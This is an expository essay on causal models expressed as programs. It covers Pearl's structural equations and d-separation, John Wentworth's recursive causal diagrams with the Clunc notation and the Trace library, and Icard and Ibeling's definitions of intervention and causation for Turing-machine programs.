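# Causal Models Written as Programs, with Recursion and Shared Structure

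## Causal graphs and what a fixed list of variables leaves out

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another, detailed enough to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them. It is usually a causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph or DAG. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The geneticist Sewall Wright used such diagrams in the 1920s. Economists and sociologists adopted them, and since the 1980s computer scientists have used them for diagnosis, planning and the study of causation.

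A causal graph requires listing every variable before drawing it. A causal model can also be written as a program. A few lines can then generate millions of variables, or infinitely many, because the same lines can run repeatedly and a piece of the program can call itself. Work on such models comes from logic, probabilistic programming (the design of languages whose programs describe probability distributions) and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is and how one could reason well). All three lines of work borrow their basic notions from ordinary causal graphs.

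### A sprinkler and four variables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses a pavement next to a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet. Each variable gets a structural equation, a rule that computes it from its direct causes and some noise:

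```
Season    = U1
Rain      = f2(Season, U2)
Sprinkler = f3(Season, U3)
Wet       = f4(Rain, Sprinkler, U4)
```

The U terms stand for everything the model omits. If they are independent of one another, the probability of any complete state of affairs splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes (its "parents"):

```
P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet)
  = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season)
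    × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)
```

If each variable has two values, a full table of the sixteen possible states needs fifteen numbers, while the factors need nine. The difference grows very quickly with the number of variables.

The model is causal because each equation represents a mechanism that keeps working when another one is changed. An intervention, written do(Sprinkler = on), replaces the sprinkler's equation with "Sprinkler = on" and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the product above, this removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and sets the sprinkler's value to "on" in the last factor.

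An example with invented numbers shows how turning the sprinkler on differs from seeing it on. Suppose there are two equally likely seasons, dry and rainy. It rains on 10% of days in the dry season and 70% in the rainy one, and the sprinkler runs on 80% of days in the dry season and 20% in the rainy one. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that the season is probably dry (80%), which puts the chance of rain at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 22%. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so the chance of rain is still 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 40%.

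An intervention affects other variables only in the direction of the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone overrides the mechanism that normally determines the flame and sets it to low while the gas is on high, the meat comes out rare and the gas stays on high.

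### Which variables screen off which

A graph also shows which facts are irrelevant to which others once certain things are known. The test for this is d-separation, and it works on paths, meaning sequences of arrows that one may follow in either direction. There are three ways for a path to pass through a middle node:

- In a chain, such as Season → Rain → Wet, the path is open until the middle node is known. Knowing whether it rained blocks it.
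- In a fork, such as Rain ← Season → Sprinkler, the same holds. Rain and sprinkler go together only because the season drives both, and knowing the season blocks the path.
- In a collider, such as Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler, the rule is reversed. The path is closed to begin with, and learning the middle node, or any later effect of it, opens it.

People tend to find the collider case odd. On a dry-season day, the chance of rain is 10% whether or not the sprinkler is on. Suppose the pavement gets wet exactly when at least one of the two occurs, and somebody finds it wet. If the sprinkler was off, it certainly rained, but if it was on, the chance of rain is still 10%. Pearl includes a fifth variable, whether the pavement is slippery, and learning that it is slippery also opens the path between the sprinkler and rain.

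A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set. Two variables with an open path between them may still be independent if influences along different paths happen to cancel. The inference from d-separation to independence also depends on a sensible choice of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three unrelated quantities X, Y and Z, where the only variables listed are the sums X + Y and Y + Z. The sums vary together because both include Y, although neither causes the other.

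A Markov blanket is one candidate for the boundary of a region. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of the region independent of everything else outside it. For a single node in a causal graph, its parents, its children and its children's other parents always suffice. The blanket of Wet consists of Rain and Sprinkler, and leaves out Season. The blanket of Rain contains Season, Wet and Sprinkler. Sprinkler has no arrow to or from Rain, but it is the other parent of the collider Wet.

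Rain and Sprinkler form a structural blanket around Wet, meaning that removing them cuts the graph in two. Other variables can screen off Wet from Season without cutting the graph. For example, if a weather log records rain and sprinkler use without error, learning the season tells someone who has read the log nothing more about whether the pavement is wet, even though no path from the season to the pavement passes through the log. Whether either kind of blanket can be the physical boundary of an agent is a separate question, and *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* distinguishes that claim from the use of blankets as a tool for inference.

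### An agent inside the world it models

This approach works well for a pavement, but less well for an agent that has to model the world it lives in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can hold all of it in mind, with an embedded agent, which is part of its environment, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of pieces. The paper does not discuss causal graphs at length, but the situation it describes places several demands on a world model that a flat causal graph meets badly. A flat graph gives every variable its own entry and does not record that parts repeat.

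The most obvious limit of a fixed list is its size. The world has more variables than the agent has room to list, and the agent is one of the things it has to model. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

A fixed list of variables also leaves out repeated structure. The world contains many sprinklers, and they work in much the same way. Koller and Pfeffer (1997), in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks*, compare building a large flat network to programming with logic circuits, because the only way to reuse a fragment is to copy it, and anyone who later corrects the original has to correct every copy. The agent may also be repeated. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as though its decision controls a second robot that runs the same source code and has had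 the same experiences. A flat graph represents the two decisions as separate nodes and doesn't show that they result from the same computation. If neither causes the other, do() on one doesn't change the other.

The agent also does not know how many objects there are. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, describe a radar screen on which an unknown number of aircraft produce identical blips. Any number of aircraft could have produced a given number of blips. One may still want to know whether two aircraft would have come dangerously close to each other if there had been five more aircraft. An open-universe model, which does not fix the number of objects or variables in advance, could answer this and many similar questions from a single description. Ibeling and Icard observe that theoretical work on causation nearly always assumes a fixed, finite set of variables.

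An agent that cannot track atoms has to think in terms of tables and chairs, and switch to a finer description when the coarse one fails. Demski and Garrabrant compare current theory to having several separate networks at different levels of accuracy, with no good account of how to move between them.

A short program looks like a promising answer to the problems of size and repetition, but its consequences may still be hard to work out even if the program itself is easy to store.

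Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and starting state of its universe and still infer what follows only very roughly. Writing the model as a program helps with storage but doesn't make those consequences any easier to compute.

### Boxes and time slices

Graphical notation has long had ways to express some repetition. One is the plate, a box around part of a graph with a number N in the corner that means "repeat N times". For a street of N gardens with the same weather, Season and Rain go outside the box and Sprinkler and Wet go inside it, so four nodes represent 2 + 2N variables. The sprinklers all share one equation, but each has its own noise.

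A dynamic Bayesian network does something similar for time. The modeller draws one time slice, adds arrows from each slice to the next, and repeats the slice as many times as needed. If pavement can stay wet overnight, an arrow runs from Wet on each day to Wet on the next, and a model of one year has 365 copies of the slice. The series can go on forever, so an infinite number of variables is not an obstacle in itself.

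In both devices, the structure can't depend on what happens, because the modeller fixes the pattern of arrows before any variable has a value. On the radar screen, which aircraft caused a given blip is one of the unknowns. The modeller can get around this by drawing an arrow from every aircraft to every blip and adding a variable that selects the real source. With 100 aircraft and 50 blips, that makes 5,000 arrows, of which at most 50 matter on any one occasion if each blip has a single source. The d-separation test uses all 5,000, so it misses independencies that hold once the sources are known. If the number of aircraft has no upper limit, a blip needs infinitely many parents. For this kind of reason, Ibeling and Icard allow a variable to depend on an unbounded number of earlier ones, whereas a dynamic Bayesian network allows only finitely many.

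Plates and slices also cannot call themselves recursively. Plates can be nested, but only to the depth that the modeller draws. Modelling plants whose branches bear further branches, to a depth that varies from plant to plant, requires a component that can contain others of its own kind.

### Five lines of program

A program can express such a plant directly:

```
def branch(t):
    length = t * noise()
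    forks  = coin(t)
    rest   = branch(t/2) + branch(t/2) if forks else 0
    return length + rest
```

Here t is the thickness of the branch, a number between 0 and 1. The function noise() draws a fresh random number, and coin(t) returns true with probability t. Each branch has its own length, and if it forks, it bears two branches of half its thickness. The program returns the total length of all the branches.

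The text of `branch` is a template, and each call is an instance with its own thickness, length, fork, rest and total. The unrolled graph contains every call that could occur, with an arrow to each variable from the variables used to compute it. It has one instance at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on without end. A single run visits only a finite part of this graph. Starting from a thickness of 0.8, the program makes about 4.5 calls on average, but the number of calls has no upper limit. An ordinary causal graph corresponds to a program without loops or if-clauses. The fourth line goes beyond such a graph because it has a condition and two self-calls.

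The word "recursive" has two meanings here. In programming, it describes a template that calls itself. In the older causal literature, including Pearl's work, a recursive model is one whose variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. The sprinkler model is recursive in Pearl's sense, although nothing in it calls itself. Using "acyclic" for Pearl's sense and "recursion" only for self-calls is clearer.

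The unrolled graph of `branch` is also acyclic, but because it is infinite, this does not guarantee that every variable has a value. Every total depends on the totals one level down, so the chain of possible causes has no first member. Ibeling and Icard exclude such chains by requiring that each variable have a whole-number time, counted from zero, with causes earlier than their effects. Without intervention, the program stops with probability one and the total has a value. If an intervention makes every branch fork, the program never stops and the total has no value, which cannot happen with a finite acyclic list of equations.

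Boundaries and distances also become less clear. One can find a blanket around the pavement by looking at the list of nodes. But the nodes next to a branch three levels up the plant exist only if the coins further down came up true, so the blanket may change from one run to the next. One can measure distance by counting arrows, but the count depends on what the modeller chose to list. Rain is one arrow from Wet, or two if "water on the ground" gets its own node. In the unrolled plant, the lengths of two sister branches are four arrows apart and those of two cousins are six apart, although the same line of the program generates them all. Each model written as a program therefore raises the questions of where a boundary lies and how far apart two variables are when the program generates the variables and nobody has listed them.

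## Wentworth's proposal: causal diagrams with repeated parts

In 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed drawing a computation as a causal graph in which the same part recurs. He called these graphs causal diagrams with symmetry. In the first half of 2020 he developed the idea into an invented programming language called Clunc and a working software library called Trace. In all three, he kept Pearl's notion of a causal model and looked for a short way to write down a very large one.

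### Factorial as an endless chain

Wentworth's first example is the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1:

```
def f(n):
    return 1 if n == 0 else n * f(n - 1)
```

In a diagram of what happens when this runs, each call has its own box. A box contains the number n, the test of whether n is 0, the product of n and the result of the next call, and the output. Each box passes n − 1 to the box below and receives that box's output. For f(5) there are boxes for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and so on, because every box contains a call and so has another box below it. All the boxes have the same wiring, and this repetition is the "symmetry" in the name. The graph is infinite, but a single box and a rule for attaching the next one describe it completely.

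One reader objected that a program with an infinite graph could never finish. Wentworth answered that the output node in each box is a switch that passes on 1 if n is 0 and the product otherwise. The output of the box for 0 therefore doesn't depend on the product or anything further down. A lazy evaluator, which computes a value only when it is needed, never goes below that box. Starting from −1, the program would run forever. Wentworth considers this an advantage, because one can look inside a real computer in the middle of an endless loop and a model of computation ought to cover that case. Ibeling and Icard's ban on causal chains without a first member would exclude even the chain for f(5), which a lazy evaluator can finish.

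The graph also lets us interpret counterfactual questions about intermediate results. For example, Wentworth asks what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. To answer this, we intervene to set the output of the box for 3 to 11. The box for 4 then returns 4 × 11 = 44, and the box for 5 returns 5 × 44 = 220 instead of 120. The boxes for smaller inputs are unaffected, so f(2) is still 2.

Questions like this are hard to answer when they are about mathematics. The factorial of 3 is provably 6, so supposing that it is 11 creates a contradiction, and there is no agreed account of what would follow from such a "logical counterfactual". Wentworth avoids the problem by asking about one step of a physical process, which somebody with access to the machine could change by flipping a few bits.

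This works for factorial because f(3) occurs only once in the run. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so the usual program for the fifth number, 5, computes the third number twice, once directly and once while computing the fourth. If one of those calls returns 11 instead of 2, the final answer is 14, and if both do, it is 23. The question "What if fib(3) were 11?" therefore has two answers, depending on whether the intervention applies to one call or to every call with that argument.

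### A function call as an intervention

In Pearl's notation, do() appears inside a probability, next to the observed facts. Wentworth's *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020) treats do() as an operation on whole models. It takes a model M and returns a new one, M′ = do(Z = 1, M), leaving M available for comparison.

The same post explains when a model can be used to answer a counterfactual, meaning a question about how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different. All the randomness has to be in variables that have no causes of their own. The earlier sprinkler, which runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days, shows why. Suppose it ran yesterday, in the dry season. Would it have run if the season had been rainy? The percentages aren't enough to answer this, because different rules fit them equally well. Let U be a random number between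 0 and 1, and suppose the sprinkler runs in the dry season when U is below 0.8. If it runs in the rainy season when U is below 0.2, the answer is "yes" with probability 25%. If it instead runs in the rainy season when U is above 0.8, the answer is certainly "no".

Wentworth's *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* then equates do() with the function call. The post introduces Clunc, a language whose basic unit, also called a clunc, is a list of named values with a rule for each. One example clunc sets x to 4, `linear` to 2x + 3 and `result` to x² + `linear`, so `result` is 27. Calling it with x = 2 makes a copy in which x is 2 and everything that depends on x is recomputed, so `result` becomes 11. Calling it with `linear` = 0 leaves x at 4 and makes `result` 16. Clunc has no declared inputs or outputs, and a caller can override any line, whereas most programming languages let a caller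 set only the inputs that the author has declared.

A commenter asked how this differed from ordinary assignment. In most languages, if a program has already computed `linear` as 11 and then sets x to 2, `linear` stays at 11. Clunc's do() makes a copy in which `linear` is 7 and leaves the original unchanged. Wentworth compared this to creating a variant of a class on the spot.

A clunc is recursive when one of its rules copies the clunc itself. The factorial clunc has a line for the next result, with the rule "take a copy of factorial with n reduced by one and read off its result". These self-calls let the language express any computation. A clunc may also contain random values, and each copy draws new ones, so do() in Clunc answers questions about interventions in general, not about what would have happened on a particular occasion.

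Clunc handles the question about f(3) less directly than the diagram does, because its do() changes a template when it is called, while the question is about one instance deep in the unrolled graph. Calling factorial with n = 5 gives access to only the outermost box, since the inner calls start again from the original text. The user therefore has to work from the inside out. A copy with n = 4 and its next result overridden to 11 returns 44, and a copy with n = 5 and its next result overridden to 44 returns 220.

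### From one gate to 352

The longest example in the post is a circuit for adding binary numbers, built entirely from NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Wentworth assumes that somebody has already modelled a single gate, including the noise in its voltage. Four of them make an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. In a slightly simplified notation:

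```
XOR:  a = 0;  b = 0
      mid    = NAND(a, b)
      left   = NAND(a, mid)
      right  = NAND(mid, b)
      result = NAND(left, right)
```

This is an ordinary causal graph with six variables, and its joint distribution has one factor per variable. Write N(z | x, y) for the probability that a NAND gate with inputs x and y outputs z, and [a = 0] for a factor that is 1 if a is 0 and otherwise 0. Then:

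```
P(a, b, mid, left, right, result)
  = [a = 0] × [b = 0]
    × N(mid | a, b) × N(left | a, mid)
    × N(right | mid, b) × N(result | left, right)
```

The last four factors all use the same function N. Calling XOR with both inputs at 1 replaces the first two factors with [a = 1] and [b = 1] and leaves the rest unchanged.

Simplifying the voltages to 0 and 1 makes it easy to follow an error through the circuit. If every NAND gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time, XOR is wrong about 3% of the time when both inputs are 0 and about 4% of the time when both are 1. A broken wire is an intervention on an internal variable. When both inputs are 1, `mid` should be 0. If it is stuck at 1, `left` and `right` both become 0, and XOR outputs 1 instead of 0.

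The next template is the full adder, which handles one column of a sum. It adds a digit from each number to the carry from the previous column.

```
ADDER:  a = 0;  b = 0;  c = 0
        half  = XOR(a, b)
        sum   = XOR(half, c)
        k1    = NAND(a, b)
        k2    = NAND(half, c)
        carry = NAND(k1, k2)
```

Each adder uses 11 NAND gates, four for each of its two XOR gates and three more. To add 32-digit binary numbers, Wentworth chains 32 adders, each taking its carry from the one before. About twenty lines of text, plus the NAND model, describe all 352 gates, each with its own noise. A 64-digit adder would have 704 gates and need almost no extra text. Fixing a mistake in the NAND model would take only one correction.

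The gate `k1` repeats a calculation, because the first XOR has already computed NAND(a, b) as its `mid`. `k2` likewise repeats the `mid` of the second XOR. Sharing these results would reduce the adder from 11 gates to nine and the whole circuit to 288. The two versions always agree when there is no noise, but two separate noisy gates can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so the versions describe different chips. The same choice between copying and sharing arises with every subroutine in a probabilistic programming language.

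The adder also has an obvious place for a boundary between columns, because they are connected only through the carry. If the digits of the two numbers are set from outside, then knowing the carry from column 16 to column 17 makes everything in the first 16 columns independent of everything in the last 16. The carry is thus a structural blanket with a single node. But this boundary depends on the adder's wiring, and Clunc has no rule that puts a boundary around a template. A caller can override or read any line in a template, so the interface of a copy depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

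Wentworth thinks of boundaries in terms of Markov blankets. Replying to a reader more used to dynamical systems, he said that scientists usually take a region of space and look for the variables that make its behaviour reproducible whatever happens elsewhere, rather than working out how one state of the whole universe leads to the next.

### Trace

Clunc was only a notation for explaining the idea. Slightly earlier, Wentworth's *Trace* (2020) set out the design of a Python library meant to hold the complete computation of any program in a form that other programs can examine and alter.

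The standard way to store a causal graph is to give each node a unique name and a list of parents. This doesn't work when parts repeat, because every box in the factorial chain has its own `n`. Trace therefore pairs each name with a context, a table that gives the meaning of the names inside it. The pair is called a symbol. To find a symbol's value, the library looks up the name in its context, and if the result is another symbol, it looks that up too.

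A function call is then a copy of a context with some entries changed. The factorial context contains an instruction to copy itself with n reduced by one, so each copy contains an instruction to make the next. The library carries out each instruction only when the result is requested. Wentworth's *Trace README* (2020) claims that such a structure takes up about as much memory as ordinary code while giving access to every instance of every variable in the run. A program can trace how the factorial of 3 was calculated by starting at the answer, 6, looking up which expression produced it and which symbols went into that expression, and continuing backwards as far as needed. Wentworth had in mind algorithms that do this routinely, such as backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how much each step affected the outcome.

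Trace also handles structure that depends on values, because a symbol's name and context can both be results of computations. For example, the if-clause in the factorial program becomes a table with two entries, "true" leading to 1 and "false" leading to n times the next result. The name to look up is the outcome of the test "n equals 0", and the library follows only the entry that the test selects. In the plain unrolled graph, the switch in every box has an arrow from the product whether or not it uses the product, so a d-separation test cannot rule out that f(5) depends on the box for −7. In Trace, the links that affect f(5) end at the box for 0. The same mechanism covers programs that write other programs and then run them.

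Wentworth wanted to ask what would have changed if certain internal variables had been different, without deciding in advance which ones. But a call in Trace, like a call in Clunc, changes a context before the computation runs. He noted that he might change the notation to favor interventions on the finished computation over interventions on the program. A commenter suggested labelling the copies with the elements of a mathematical group, which would also make it possible to describe where one copy lies relative to another.

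### A map that is part of the territory

Wentworth came to this proposal from embedded agency, specifically the question of how a small part of the world can represent the rest. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he recalls that one of his starting points was the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But all of this is chemistry, and the chemicals that make up the model are as much a part of the world as the food outside the cell.

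Suppose the world is one enormous causal graph, called the territory. Some of its nodes are inside the bacterium and form a smaller causal graph, called the map. Wentworth asks when an intervention on the map corresponds to an intervention on the territory. An organism that plans has to answer questions such as "how much food would I find if I kept going straight?" by running its internal model with a changed input. The answer is useful only if the model's outcome matches what would happen in the world.

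He says the formalism must be able to represent the underlying physics, the process by which the territory produces the map, counterfactual questions asked of the map, and any computation that an agent might perform. Causal diagrams with repeated parts seem to him the natural candidate. They suit physics because the same laws apply at every place and time, so the graph of the world repeats. For instance, a simulation of a moving object computes each position from the previous one by the same rule, which gives a long chain of identical steps. They suit the agent's calculations because those are programs. Since a computer is a physical object, the graph of a program and the graph of the transistors running it describe the same events at two levels of detail.

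*Logical Representation of Causal Models* describes an agent in similar terms. An agent has a model that predicts the results of actions, and it chooses an action by performing some computation on that model. This is easier to study if the model is an explicit object that another part of the graph can take as its input.

The formalism makes the question about maps and territories precise but doesn't answer it. When even the compressed description is too big, repetition doesn't help us decide what to leave out, which is the subject of most of Wentworth's later work.

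### Do short programs always repeat a part?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that reproduces the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Wentworth would like to weight causal diagrams in a similar way, so that an infinite graph with a short description still gets some probability. He left open how to learn such diagrams in practice. He would let a description be shortened only by reusing a subcircuit, so he is not interested in graphs that a short program could generate but that contain no repeated parts.

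Several readers doubted that this restriction achieves anything. One offered Rule 110 as a short program without the required symmetry. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed table determines every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The resulting patterns can be extremely irregular, and with suitable starting values Rule 110 can carry out any computation. But if repeated subcircuits can also carry out any computation, the reader argued, then the proposal amounts to Solomonoff induction, with description lengths that differ by at most a constant.

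Wentworth answered with an analogy. The digits 123123123… contain copies of themselves, while 123456789101112… follow a rule but never settle into a repeating block. He argued that expanding a program's calls only produces patterns of the first kind. Another reader was unconvinced and thought that giving the repeated block extra memory could always turn the second kind into the first.

Rule 110 is a poor example for the objection because its causal graph is regular. Every cell has three parents in the previous row and uses the same table, and only the values are irregular. The point about the constant is stronger. Any language that can express all computations can include an interpreter of fixed length for any other language. A restriction to repeated subcircuits can therefore lengthen the description of a set of outputs by at most the length of the interpreter, although that may matter a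 lot for a small set of data.

However, the interpreter has the wrong internal structure. Its graph represents the interpreter running, and it contains the causal structure of the system that produced the data only as stored text. Much simpler programs can also differ internally while returning the same output. For example, a program can compute the factorial of 5 with a running product, which goes through 5, 20, 60 and 120. It returns the same answer as the recursive version, but no node holds the factorial of 3, so there is nothing to set to 11. The objectors seem to be right about predicting outputs. But Wentworth wants to know what would happen after an internal change, and two programs with identical outputs can be different hypotheses about that.

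### Bell's inequality

Wentworth also claimed that our universe appears to be one giant causal graph with symmetry. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, objected that quantum physics rules this out at microscopic precision.

A simple game shows why. Two players in distant rooms each flip a coin and answer "yes" or "no" without communicating. They win if their answers differ when both coins show heads, or agree otherwise. In the obvious causal graph, the players' shared preparation affects both answers, and each coin affects only the answer in its own room. Whatever probabilities are attached to this graph, the players win at most 75% of the time. If they measure a pair of entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time, which violates Bell's inequality, the mathematical limit that the graph imposes.

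Wentworth replied that the trouble comes from taking particles and measurements as the variables. If the variable is instead the wavefunction, which describes the quantum state of the whole system, then an equation determines how it changes over time, and the result is a classical causal model. Kosoy thought one could learn very little from such a model because it is a single deterministic chain, leaves out the observations people actually make, and no longer represents the world as made of parts, which was one of the attractions of the approach. Wentworth maintained that the wavefunction has plenty of internal structure, even if that structure doesn't correspond to places and objects, and that relating such low-level parts to familiar high-level ones is what a theory of abstraction should do.

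Kosoy's objection seems decisive against a causal graph whose nodes are local events at the smallest scale. But she granted that useful approximate descriptions of the world look like causal graphs, and models of bacteria or adders need nothing more. She had a separate doubt about the whole programme, because she expects progress on embedded agency to come from agents with incomplete models and from treating traps (mistakes an agent can't undo) properly, not from opening up black boxes.

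### Which way the arrow points in a resistor

A reader also objected that cause and effect belong to the way people think and are not found in physics. When a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, it carries a current of 1 milliamp, and an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current. If the supply instead holds the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across the resistor is 1 volt, and the engineer would say that the current causes the voltage. The resistor and both readings are the same in the two circuits, but the causal arrow is reversed.

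In *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, Wentworth argued that the circuits would respond differently if someone interfered with them. With the voltage supply, replacing the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one lowers the current to half a milliamp and leaves the voltage unchanged. With the current supply, the same replacement raises the voltage to 2 volts and leaves the current unchanged. A model with an arrow from voltage to current is right about the first case and wrong about the second. He thinks it is a mistake to consider the resistor alone, because the supply determines which model is correct, and anyone can check by swapping the resistor.

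The discussion raised two complications. First, unless somebody swaps the resistor, the argument supports one counterfactual with another, and the respondent conceded that counterfactuals are ultimately part of the map. Second, a current supply is typically a voltage supply with a controller that measures the current and keeps correcting it. The causes inside the box form a loop, but each step goes forward in time, so the unrolled graph has no cycles. A thermostat works similarly. "The setting determines the temperature" is a good causal model of a heated room, but no single arrow in the physics corresponds to it. Wentworth believed that simplified models like this can be correct in a real sense that nobody had yet worked out properly.

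Writing a causal model as a program therefore doesn't determine which way the arrows should go. One template could have voltage determine current and another could have current determine voltage, and both would run. Which one is correct for a given resistor depends on what the resistor is connected to, so a modeller has to check the surrounding circuit before reusing either template.

### After Trace

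Wentworth released Trace in March 2020, warning that it was brand-new, that its syntax would probably change and that it was "pretty terrible" as a language for people to write in. It was part of *Abstraction 2020*, a series of posts he wrote with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The next post in the series defined abstraction in terms of the information about one part of the world that remains relevant far away from it. By his 2022 interview with AXRP, his subject was natural abstractions, the summaries of the world that many different minds might arrive at independently. The idea behind Clunc outlasted the software, and an April 2024 post on how to picture agents that reason by probability still links to it.

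Other people have built languages that do much of what Clunc describes. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming* lists three probabilistic languages with built-in causal operations: OmegaC, MultiVerse and ChiRho. OmegaC has an intervention operator, but supporting it requires an unusual order of evaluation and a rule that makes the meaning of a name depend on where the call comes from. One of OmegaC's developers had pointed out in the comments on Clunc that Wentworth's do() behaves the same way.

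There is also a substantial theory of when one causal model correctly represents another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for explaining the inner workings of AI models, where the territory is a trained network and the map is a simpler algorithm that people can follow. They define an intervention as any operation that takes a variable's old mechanism and returns a new one. An intervention can therefore set a variable to a value, but it can also double a gate's output or make it noisier while leaving the gate connected to its inputs.

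## Icard and Ibeling: what counts as cause and intervention in a program

Wentworth's do() works because each name in a clunc stands for one value. Most programs, however, carry out instructions in order, overwrite earlier results and sometimes run forever. In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Icard defined intervention and causation for every kind of program. He was interested in sentences about what would have happened, and in the old idea that people understand them by running a simulation in their heads. He and Duligur Ibeling then worked out which programs behave like ordinary causal models.

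### Holding a variable fixed

Icard treats a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of instructions and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The tape holds infinitely many whole-number variables, X0, X1, X2 and so on. The numbers on the tape when the machine halts are its output, and a machine that never halts has no output.

An intervention takes the code of a program and returns altered code. The new program starts by writing the chosen values on the tape. Before every instruction, it checks whether the current cell belongs to one of the chosen variables. If so, it does everything the instruction requires except change the value. The variable therefore keeps its value for the whole run, whereas an ordinary assignment at the start would last only until the program overwrote it. An intervention can fix infinitely many variables at once, as long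 as a computable rule specifies which variables to fix and at what values.

Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, notes that a program can detect an intervention on a variable by trying to change it and checking whether the change takes effect. Suppose a program switches X from 0 to 1, checks X, and switches it back. If the first switch had no effect, the program sets Y to 1. Without an intervention, X and Y both end at 0. If an intervention holds X at 0, Y ends at 1, even though X would have ended at 0 anyway. This can't happen in an ordinary acyclic model, because replacing the equation for X with "X = 0" makes no difference if X is already 0.

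### Bea and Cam

One of Icard's examples has a similar effect without any trick. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would each look to see whether the other was already on the way. If not, each would get ready and go, without looking again. With slightly longer names than Icard's, the program is:

```
if Alf = 1 and CamGoes = 0:  BeaIntends = 1
if Alf = 1 and BeaGoes = 0:  CamIntends = 1
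BeaGoes = BeaIntends
CamGoes = CamIntends
```

All five variables start at 0. If we set Alf to 1, neither neighbour sees the other going, so both go. If we set both Alf and BeaGoes to 1, Cam sees Bea going and stays at home. So the program makes two sentences true: "If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go" and "If Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go".

Structural equations can't make both sentences true, because they satisfy a rule called composition. If setting A would make B and C true, then setting A and B together would also make C true. Suppose the equations have a solution in which Alf is in trouble and both neighbours go. It remains a solution when Bea's equation is replaced with "BeaGoes = 1", because she already goes in it. According to Icard, the two sentences also can't both be true under accounts of counterfactuals that compare possible worlds by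 similarity.

The four lines mean something different if they are read as simultaneous equations. When Alf is in trouble, Bea goes if and only if Cam doesn't, so the equations have one solution in which only Bea goes and another in which only Cam goes.

Composition holds again if we split BeaGoes into two variables, one for whether Bea is on her way when Cam looks and one for whether she goes in the end. Alf's trouble makes the second variable 1 but leaves the first at 0, so the rule no longer applies to the two sentences. Icard accepts that explicit times would remove the conflict, but he wants a model that specifies as little about time as the sentences do. Composition therefore fails only if we treat a variable as a place where the program stores successive values, rather than giving each write its own node.

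### Arrows that nobody can rule out

In Icard's definition, X directly causes Y if there are two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, differ only in the value of X, and lead to different values of Y. Alf's trouble directly causes BeaIntends but not BeaGoes, because it makes no difference to BeaGoes once BeaIntends is fixed. The resulting graph has a cycle from BeaGoes to CamIntends to CamGoes to BeaIntends and back to BeaGoes, even though the program runs its four lines only once.

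Finding the arrows is easy for a program as short as this, but Icard proves that no method works for all programs. To search for an arrow from X to Y, we try every possible pair of interventions, running each a few steps at a time so that a run that never halts doesn't block the others, and stop when a pair gives different results. The search eventually finds the arrow if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. Questions like this, where a search can confirm a "yes" but not a "no", are called semi-decidable.

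We can't do better, because a general test for arrows would let us determine whether any given program always returns the same result, and by a standard theorem no general test for that exists. Given any program that turns one number into another, we can write a second one that runs it on X1 and stores the result in X2. X1 then directly causes X2 exactly if the first program can return two different results. For instance, the first program could return 1 if its input is an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. Determining whether the arrow is there would then settle Goldbach's conjecture.

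Icard's second result is that programs can have almost any causal graph. If a graph is computably enumerable, meaning that a computer can list its arrows one by one, perhaps without ever finishing, then some program has exactly that graph. In his construction, the program looks for the first two variables that aren't 0 and uses the value of the first to decide which of the two to treat as the possible cause. It then searches the list for an arrow from that variable to the other. If it finds one, it copies the cause's value into the effect and halts. Otherwise it runs forever, so the run has no result that could show an influence.

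The program in Icard's sketch has some arrows that the list lacks. For example, the list might have arrows from X1 to X2 and from X1 to X3, but none from X2 to X3. If X1 is 2, X3 starts at 1 and everything else is 0, the program copies X1 into X3. If X2 is also above 0, the program works on X1 and X2 instead and leaves X3 unchanged, so X2 makes a difference to X3. A small change fixes this. Every variable up to some point specifies the pair to be tested, and the program runs forever unless they all specify the same pair. Changing the pair that one variable specifies then prevents the program from halting, so the unwanted arrow disappears.

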